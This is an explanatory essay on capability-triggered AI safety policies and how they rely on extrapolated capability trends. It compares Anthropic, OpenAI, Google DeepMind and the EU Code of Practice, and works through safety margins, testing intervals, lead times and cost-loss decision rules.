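# Safety policies that trigger on extrapolated trends when trends can break

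## What is a capability-triggered safety policy, and why does it depend on trends?

A capability-triggered safety policy requires stronger protections for an AI model once the model can do certain dangerous things. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is called a capability threshold, and the protections are called safeguards. Safeguards include filters that block harmful requests and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, nine of which use capability thresholds. Such policies are no longer entirely voluntary, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds.

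### The if-then form

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote the rule behind a capability-triggered safety policy as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and added that the developer will delay its work if the mitigations are not ready.

His main example is a novice who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. If a model could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent, two requirements apply. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get such advice, and it must store the weights so that a terrorist group is very unlikely to obtain them. The second requirement matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training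 that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current policy of the company that makes Claude, has a similar threshold.

The rule is attractive partly because people can accept it without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive. It requires safeguards soon if the capability arrives soon, and little more than testing if it never does.

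In practice, though, nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean letting novices build and release a weapon. Karnofsky describes safer approximations, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism, but they are expensive and slow, and most evaluations at the time he wrote were quicker tests that are easier than the real task. Safeguards also take time to put in place after a developer decides to build them, and this delay is called the lead time. A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold must either stop work or go without a safeguard for a dangerous model until the lead time has passed. So policies require developers to act at some distance below the threshold, called the safety margin or buffer. To choose this margin, a developer has to make a claim about a trend, namely how fast its models are approaching the threshold.

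### Four kinds of trigger

The trigger is the observation or forecast that puts the requirement into force. The most direct trigger is a measured capability. The developer tests a model, and a score above a set threshold makes the safeguards mandatory. This relies on a stable relation between test results and what the model can do in the world. It fails if the model could do much better with prompting, tools or training that the testers didn't try, a shortfall called the elicitation gap. Measurement also depends on a trend, though less visibly, because results go out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, required a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure explained below) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Such a schedule assumes that models do not cross the whole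 safety margin between rounds.

A developer can also act on the capabilities it forecasts for a model that does not exist yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies to adapt, requires the developer to argue before each larger training run that the next model will stay below the thresholds, and to train no further than the argument allows. The evidence includes scaling laws, which are curves relating performance to the resources used in training. Using them this way assumes that a curve fitted to existing models will also hold for larger ones.

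Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input rather than a capability. Its practical advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended it as the best available way to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. An input trigger depends on a given amount of compute continuing to produce roughly the same level of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes this link as once fairly reliable but now weakening.

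Finally, a policy can respond to the rate of progress. One of Anthropic's current thresholds can apply when the company observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the earlier rate, if automated research is a plausible cause. This threshold is meant to respond to a change in trend, which is a source of error for the other triggers. But doubling is clearly defined only if the earlier rate was steady.

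### Effective compute, the time horizon and the ECI

Effective compute is one of three measures of progress that recur in the charts and policies discussed in later sections. It combines the quantity of computation with the quality of the algorithms. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as the improvement in performance that the baseline model would gain from K times as much training compute. If a developer uses three times the compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, so the yearly factor becomes 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

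Growth of this kind is hard to read on an ordinary axis because the latest year dwarfs all the earlier ones. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so it appears as a straight line. The line for 81-fold yearly growth is exactly twice as steep as the line for ninefold growth, because the logarithm of 81 is twice the logarithm of 9.

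The unit also affects whether tests become more frequent when growth speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective compute from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, at over tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months. If the exponential growth rate doubled, to a hundredfold a year, the same rise would take under four months. Tests tied to effective compute would then happen more often without anyone changing the rule, while tests on a six-month schedule would still happen every six months.

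A single multiplier overstates how reliably algorithmic progress can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that displaced it, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. They conclude that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the scale of training and on which older algorithm is the baseline. Changing the baseline can make the same progress look exponential or absent.

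The time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. For each AI system, they then fit a curve that gives the probability of success as a function of that human time. The horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to the human expert's time, not how long GPT-5 worked alone; AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not cover all work of that length. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

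Charts of the time horizon normally have a logarithmic axis because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 196 days over the whole series in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which growth eventually levels off, because the early part of that curve looks exponential and small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence about when growth will stop.

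The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. The results do not determine the scale's zero or the size of a point, so Epoch AI fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If it had chosen 0 and 100 instead, every gap between scores would be five times as large, but the models would be the same. It therefore makes no sense to call a model at 165 ten percent more capable than one at 150.

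Comparisons of gaps and slopes are still meaningful. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year for earlier models. The ratio of those rates would stay the same under any such rescaling. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis. When Epoch AI launched it, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line in the ECI goes with exponential growth in task length.

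### How a trend breaks

In an invented example, a developer tests its best model every quarter and gets scores of 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110 in quarters 0 to 5. The capability threshold is 120, and the safeguard has a lead time of four quarters. The trend, the regular pattern in the series, is a rise of two points a quarter. If that line is extended beyond the last measurement, which is called extrapolation, it reaches 120 in quarter 10. Work on the safeguard therefore has to begin in quarter 6, when the line reaches 112. The developer makes 112 its trigger, which leaves a safety margin of eight points.

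A trend break is a lasting change in the pattern. In a level shift, the series jumps once and then continues at its old rate. In a slope change, the rate changes. The table shows four ways to continue the series.

| Quarter | Old trend continues | Level shift of 6 points | Slope doubles | Slope halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 112 | 118 | 114 | 111 |
| 7 | 114 | 120 | 118 | 112 |
| 8 | 116 | 122 | 122 | 113 |
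| 9 | 118 | 124 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 120 | 126 | 130 | 115 |

Statisticians put both kinds of break into one equation, called segmented regression. In the form that *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* uses, it reads:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Y is the score in quarter t, and T is the time of the break, here quarter 5. D is 0 up to the break and 1 after it, and ε is noise. The old trend has β₀ = 100 and β₁ = 2. A level shift of six points means β₂ = 6, a doubled slope means β₃ = 2, and a halved slope means β₃ = −1. *Time series analysis for psychological research* notes that β₂ and β₃ can both be nonzero. Changes are measured against the old line, extrapolated past the break. In quarter 6, the doubled slope has moved the score only two points from that line, a difference that a little noise could hide.

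The example also shows that choosing a safety margin requires a forecast of the rate of progress. The warning time is the margin divided by that rate, and it must be at least as long as the lead time. An eight-point margin gives four quarters of warning at two points a quarter, but only two at four points a quarter, and with quarterly testing, part of that time passes before a test shows that the model has crossed the trigger. A level shift of eight points would have been worse, because the model would have gone from below the trigger to the threshold between two tests.

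### Late safeguards and early ones

When progress speeds up, safeguards are late. In every column, the developer starts building the safeguard when a test first shows 112 or more. After the level shift, that happens in quarter 6 and the safeguard is ready in quarter 10, but the model reaches the threshold in quarter 7. With the doubled slope, the model crosses the threshold between quarters 7 and 8. In both cases the trigger fires, but too late for the safeguard to be ready in time. If the model had jumped past the threshold between tests, this would have been a missed alarm, meaning that the trigger failed to fire before the crossing. The developer can hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, as the if-then policy requires, but it loses time and perhaps ground to competitors. Holding the model back does not undo a theft, because later security cannot recover weights that somebody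 has already copied.

If progress slows, safeguards are ready before they are needed, and the resources spent on them bring no present benefit. With the halved slope, the trigger fires in quarter 7 and the safeguard is ready in quarter 11, four quarters before the model reaches 120. If progress stopped at 112, the safeguard would sit unused indefinitely. A trigger that fires when the threshold is not near is a false alarm. Safeguards can take considerable staff time; Anthropic expected its stronger security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Filters also inconvenience users, because developers struggle to make models reliably refuse dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones.

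For a weapon that could kill very many people, it seems reasonable to accept several false alarms to avoid one missed alarm. But Karnofsky presented the if-then form partly as a compromise with people who doubt that the dangerous capability will arrive soon, or ever. They would have to accept little beyond testing until a model came close to having the capability. If an extrapolated trend triggers the policy years too early, they have to accept further measures because of a forecast they never agreed with.

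## How do existing safety policies use forecasts?

Safety margins depend on the speed of progress, which written policies estimate in different ways. Some set a numerical margin, while others ask staff for an informal estimate. Anthropic has tried both since 2023 and explains in its published revisions why it dropped the numerical margin.

### The sixfold margin of 2023

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would belong to ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training an ASL-3 model, and to pause training if it had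 not.

To keep this promise, Anthropic had to notice during training that a model was getting close to ASL-3. It scheduled tests "after every 4x jump in effective compute" and every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a new training run. It intended the tests as conservative "warning signs" that would give a positive result below the level of real concern. Anthropic set the safety margin at sixfold effective compute, larger than the testing interval, so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

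Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the tests should give a positive result from 10 units upwards. A model tested just below 10 units passes, and the fourfold rule allows it to reach almost 40 before the next test. That test gives a positive result, and the model can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches 60. This growth takes about two months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about one month if it grows a hundredfold. The three-monthly tests would often catch the model earlier, but a single large training run can increase effective compute by a factor of 1.5 much faster than the yearly average rate.

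Two months is a short time to build a security system, but the margin did not have to allow enough time to build one, because Anthropic had promised to pause. If progress was faster than expected, the company would lose time, but the model would stay below the threshold. The scheme could therefore tolerate a wrong forecast of the speed of progress, but not a wrong estimate of the margin. A test that only gave a positive result at 50 units would let a model pass at 49 and go on to almost 200.

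Anthropic also set out what it would do in case of error. If a test gave a positive result before the safeguards were ready, staff would pause training and check whether the test had been too strict. If it had, and the model was not close to ASL-3, they would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model had already passed the threshold, they would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. If a model on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers.

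Explicit forecasts had only a small role. Before each training run, staff would estimate the new model's capabilities, including how likely it was to reach the next ASL. These forecasts were meant to inform executives and the board, and Anthropic described them as "not hard commitments".

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, and the review remains in its log of the policy's revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The company reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It also acknowledged that the tests in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Its techniques could not give confident predictions of this margin, so it had relied on "empirical observations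 and rough predictions".

To establish a sixfold margin, testers need to know how a model that is just dangerous enough would score, and how a model with a sixth of its effective compute would score, before the dangerous model exists. They must therefore forecast how both test results and real capability change over a sixfold increase in effective compute. An error in either forecast changes the size of the margin without anyone noticing.

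Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That judgment may have been right for the models of 2024. But a margin is meant to protect against a jump between tests, and Anthropic accepted a margin it had not established because it considered jumps unlikely. If the trend had broken, its reason for accepting the risk would no longer have held.

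Version 2.0 of the policy, also from October 2024, dropped the sixfold margin. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict the right margin confidently, though it still aimed to do so. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well.

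### Informal forecasts in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) describes the new procedure, which began with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model qualified if it met the fourfold rise or six-month rule, which Anthropic kept in version 2.2. The company used calendar time for the six-month part because it had no metric for improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

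In the full assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These enhancements include better prompting, fine-tuning and software that lets a model work as an agent. They count as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic left some headroom because someone might steal a model or fine-tune it in the months after the test. But the assessment excluded surprising advances, which are one kind of upward trend break, so a model could meet the standard and still cross the threshold after an unexpected advance in elicitation.

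Forecasting was the last of the assessment's four parts, after an analysis of possible threats, the tests and a check on elicitation. Staff estimated how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would perform on the same tasks by the next round. Anthropic called these estimates informal and hoped to improve them "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet reliable enough for that purpose. The policy set no probability at which a forecast alone would make safeguards mandatory.

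More of the policy's safety margin came from the burden of proof. If staff could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This gives a margin without a number, because safeguards apply earlier when tests are worse at ruling out a capability. Anthropic foresaw a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. If a model was only just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the safeguards were ready.

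Anthropic also had a concrete early sign for the two thresholds about models that could automate AI research. It considered showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks enough to rule out both. By the time a model could do these tasks, the company aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and it would begin testing for the thresholds. This checkpoint also relied on an assumption about speed, since it would give useful warning only if progress from these tasks to automated research took longer than the remaining preparations.

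If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company could use interim measures with the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities until the security standard was in place.

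Anthropic did act on the burden of proof. According to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025 and applied them as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. But the rule depends on tests that can still show that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of the two research thresholds, but wrote that confidently ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

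### Risk reports and "strong arguments"

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, still has capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends to the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This replaces the earlier approach of tying each threshold to a numbered safety level with a fixed list of controls, which Anthropic had come to regard as "overly rigid". Anthropic wrote that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

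Anthropic's main instrument is now the risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model, and unreleased models that pose significant additional risks. In each report, Anthropic describes the possible threats, the safeguards and the evidence on capabilities, and explains whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. After a sudden jump in capabilities, Anthropic would therefore have to publish this discussion and then judge whether anything more was needed.

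One reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore arrive after the decision that depended on it.

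The other reasons were political. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but government action had been slow. Some safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. The think tank RAND had described its most demanding security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

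Version 3.0 adds a forecast about competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor "will soon develop such a model". Before proceeding, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise does not apply if Anthropic expects a competitor to catch up soon, although another one may if all such competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic's willingness to wait now depends partly on its estimate of other companies' progress, which it knows less about than its own.

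Williams and Freund, who reviewed the new version for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were most worried by the loss of the commitment to pause. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risk seriously, and that a report which finds the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment would not provoke the same reaction. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. An outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions.

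After a closer look, Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the previous version had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They also report one of Anthropic's arguments, that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or a pause. The same incentive affects forecasts, since a company that must act on its own prediction has a reason to predict slow progress.

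For a policy that depends on a trend, losing the mandatory pause matters more than losing the numbered levels. In 2023, the pause made a wrong forecast tolerable because no more dangerous model would be created during the lead time. Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, but in general no trigger now requires it to do so.

A later revision, version 3.4, lets Anthropic apply its rate-of-progress threshold on the basis of expectations alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which the company did so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The company's October roadmap includes a planned policy on the speed of AI development, as a possible complement to rules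 on releasing dangerous models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### OpenAI: a forecast that can trigger safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, set a testing interval of every twofold increase in effective compute, which was shorter than Anthropic's. The April 2025 version has two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones.

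The High and Critical thresholds differ in when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for a High model before releasing it, so testing the model after training is usually early enough. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development. If OpenAI waited for a test result, it would already have created the model that the safeguards were meant to contain. The requirement therefore covers models that reach "or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level. In principle this is stronger than Anthropic's informal forecasts of 2025, because the forecast itself triggers the requirement.

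OpenAI needs the forecast because one of its two indicators for Critical self-improvement capability can be confirmed only after months of faster progress. To meet this indicator, which the framework calls lagging, AI would have to bring about an improvement as large as the step between two generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. The requirement would therefore take effect late unless OpenAI forecast the faster progress or saw the other indicator, an AI agent better than human research scientists.

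OpenAI's framework sets no numerical margin or probability at which a model counts as "forecasted to reach" a level. Staff run automated tests, and results above an indicator threshold can lead to deeper investigation. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees then assesses the evidence and advises the company's leadership. So the people who decide whether a forecast is strong enough work for the company that would bear the burden of acting on it.

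OpenAI has also used expectations to prepare for the High level. In June 2025 it announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in that area, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This precaution, which Anthropic had also taken in May, avoided the need to prove that a model had reached the threshold.

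### Google DeepMind: a forecast inside the test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company uses early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Setting the alert threshold therefore requires a forecast of how far models will advance between rounds.

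The invented example in the previous section has quarterly tests, progress of two points a quarter and a critical level of 120. An alert at 118 is just sufficient, because a model that scores slightly less will still be below 120 at the next test. If the rate doubles to four points a quarter, a model at 117 triggers no alert and scores 121 at the next test. To get the same protection, Google DeepMind would have to lower the alert to 116 or test twice as often, and do so before the faster rate had appeared in several rounds of results.

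In the first version of its safety policy, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval would have used up Anthropic's entire 2023 safety margin, so Google DeepMind's alerts had to come earlier to give the same protection. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with regular testing and added that the company intended to evaluate models that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities over earlier ones. That is a sensible response to a possible level shift, but it helps only if someone suspects the jump before the model's regular tests.

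After an alert, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an alert in 2025 because its cybersecurity results were above the alert threshold, though still below the critical level. Google DeepMind thought a revision might reach that level within the next few months, and it responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. The test worked as an early warning, since the company began to act while the dangerous capability was still only a prediction.

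### The EU Code: forecasts with dates

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for the most explicit forecasts. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute.

A signatory must define risk tiers for its models, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that has not yet been reached. It must then estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other providers. The signatory must also state its assumptions and uncertainties.

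This lets others check the forecast. If a provider writes that it expects to reach the next tier in 18 to 30 months and reaches it in nine, the error is on record. The EU's AI Office receives the provider's framework and can ask which assumption failed. Anthropic's informal 2025 estimates had no such dates. The timeline is still a planning document, and a date in it does not by itself put a safeguard into force.

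The Code also requires a safety margin when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify the size. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that did not bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. One of the Code's examples of what to consider is the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A provider whose earlier forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred should therefore choose a larger margin. Past accuracy is a better basis for a margin than the sixfold figure had, but any provider will need several rounds of forecasts before its record is long enough to use this way.

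If a risk is unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the provider must reduce it to an acceptable level before proceeding, for example by restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. Because this rule covers foreseeable risks, it gives forecasts some binding force, as OpenAI's rule for the Critical level does, but it leaves the first judgment about what is foreseeable to the provider.

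### How large the margins are

Nobody has replaced the sixfold figure with a better number. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tentatively suggests defining thresholds by the estimated risk a model would pose without safeguards, and setting the ASL-3 threshold at one-hundredth of the ASL-4 threshold. If a company placed ASL-4 at a risk of one in 10,000, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million.

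Such a margin is easier to justify to the public than a multiple of effective compute, because it refers to harm. But a developer can't tell from the margin how much time it has. If the estimated risk rose tenfold with each generation of models, a hundredfold margin would last for two generations, and a single unusually large step could use it up. The developer would also need to turn test results into probabilities of catastrophe, which is harder than the prediction that Anthropic gave up in 2024.

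The table compares the policies. In the last column, a wrong forecast means that models advance faster than the developer expected, unless otherwise noted.

| Policy | What triggers it | Who makes the forecast | Size of the margin | What happens if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | A positive warning-sign test; tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Anthropic staff before each training run, without binding force | Sixfold in effective compute | Anthropic pauses training; if the model has passed the threshold, it locks down the weights and considers deleting them. If the test was too strict, it writes a new one |
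| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Failure to show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold | Anthropic staff, informally, in each full assessment | No number; wider when tests are less conclusive | Anthropic uses interim safeguards, or withdraws the model or deletes its weights, and pauses training of comparable models |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic's judgment that a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | No number | Anthropic reassesses the risk and publishes its reasons for continuing; its promises to delay depend on competitors |
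| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A model reaches High or Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will reach Critical | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | No number | Safeguards for a Critical model begin only after it has reached that level |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A result above the alert threshold of an early-warning test | Google DeepMind, when it sets the alert | No number; enough to last until the next round of tests | A model can reach the critical level before the response plan is ready |
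| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A model reaches a risk tier, or the provider can foresee an unacceptable risk | The provider, which may use joint forecasts | No number; must allow for later gains and past accuracy | The provider must restrict, withdraw or hold back the model until the risk is acceptable |

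## When must a test anticipate a capability instead of measuring it?

Four quantities determine how far below a capability threshold a policy has to act: the time between tests, the lead time of the safeguards, the speed of progress and the elicitation gap. A short formula combines them and also gives how many months late the safeguards will be if the trend speeds up.

### A formula for the safety margin

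Suppose a capability doubles every D months, as the time horizon has roughly done. In t months it doubles t/D times. The developer tests its best model every T months, and a safeguard takes L months to put in place.

The developer has to plan for unlucky timing. A model may score just below the trigger on one test, and the developer may not learn that it has crossed until the next test, T months later. If work on the safeguard starts then, it will take another L months. If capability doubles every D months, it will have risen by (T + L)/D doublings between the first test and the completion of the safeguard.

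Tests also understate what a model can do. If the elicitation gap is e doublings, the model's real ability lies e doublings above its score. The trigger therefore has to lie below the threshold by this distance:

margin = (T + L)/D + e doublings

A developer might test quarterly (T = 3), with a lead time of six months (L = 6) and an elicitation gap of half a doubling (e = 0.5). If the doubling time is seven months (D = 7), slightly longer than the 196 days that METR measured, the margin is 9/7 + 0.5, or about 1.8 doublings, which is a factor of about 3.45. If the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, the developer would have to act at 11.6 hours. With a doubling time of four months (D = 4), the margin is 2.75 doublings, a factor of 6.7, and the developer would have to act at 5.9 hours.

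Suppose the developer sizes its margin for D = 7 and the trend changes. The elicitation gap uses up half a doubling, leaving 1.29 doublings for progress. The table counts months from the last test the model passed.

| Actual doubling time | Test reveals the crossing of the trigger | Model reaches the threshold | Safeguard is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 3 | Month 5.1 | Month 9 | 3.9 months late |
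| 7 months | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 9 | Just in time |
| 14 months | Month 3 | Month 18 | Month 9 | 9 months early |

Even if the developer in the first row happened to test on the day the model reached the trigger, the safeguard would be almost a month late.

The delay can't exceed nine months in this example, because the safeguard always arrives nine months after the test that the model passed. But there is no such limit on how dangerous the model becomes in the meantime. When the safeguard is ready, the model's capability is almost twice the threshold at D = 4, and would be about 210 times the threshold at D = 1.

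A mistake about the tests can do more harm than a mistake about the trend. If the real elicitation gap e is 1.5 doublings instead of 0.5, and the doubling time D is still 7 months, the safeguard is seven months late. Tests can also cause false alarms. Karnofsky points out that a model may pass a test because it has memorised similar tasks, which makes e negative.

The calculation also requires T to be a fixed interval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gave Google DeepMind 10% for the frequency of its tests. The company said it might test more often if the rate of progress made its "safety buffer" inadequate, but it did not say how large the buffer was. The assessment recommends testing frequently and at regular intervals, because a jump may already be too large for safeguards to catch up by the time a developer notices it. A jump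 of one doubling between two tests adds a full doubling to the margin, whatever the rate of the trend.

Developers cannot choose D, but they have some control over T and L. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that very capable AI may or may not arrive before 2030, and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that fit into current development if time turns out to be short. Suppose the developer in the example had prepared its safeguard in advance, leaving only one month's work. At D = 4 it would need a margin of 1.5 doublings, so the 1.8 it had set aside for the slower trend would have been enough.

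### The probability at which acting early pays

The formula requires a value for D, which nobody knows for the coming months. Weather forecasting has a rule for people who must pay for a precaution before they know whether a storm will come. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits the rule to Thompson in 1952.

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, derived the rule for an organiser who may have to cancel an event. Let C be the cost of cancelling, H the loss if the event goes ahead in bad weather, and p the probability of bad weather. Cancelling costs C whatever happens. Going ahead costs H with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is pH on average. Cancelling is therefore the better choice if C is less than pH, or

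p > C/H

In a safety policy, p is the probability that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguard is ready if the developer does not start building it early. C is the cost of starting early, and H is the loss that starting early avoids.

Karnofsky mentions Covid-19 as a reference point for a very large loss and cites an estimate that it would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. A model without safeguards might not cause such a catastrophe, so H has to include the chance that it does. The table assumes that starting early costs $100 million, an invented figure, and that the safeguard prevents the whole loss.

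| Chance that a model without the safeguard causes the catastrophe | Loss avoided, on average (H) | Start early if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $13.8 trillion | 0.0007% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13.8 billion | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.38 billion | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $138 million | 72% |

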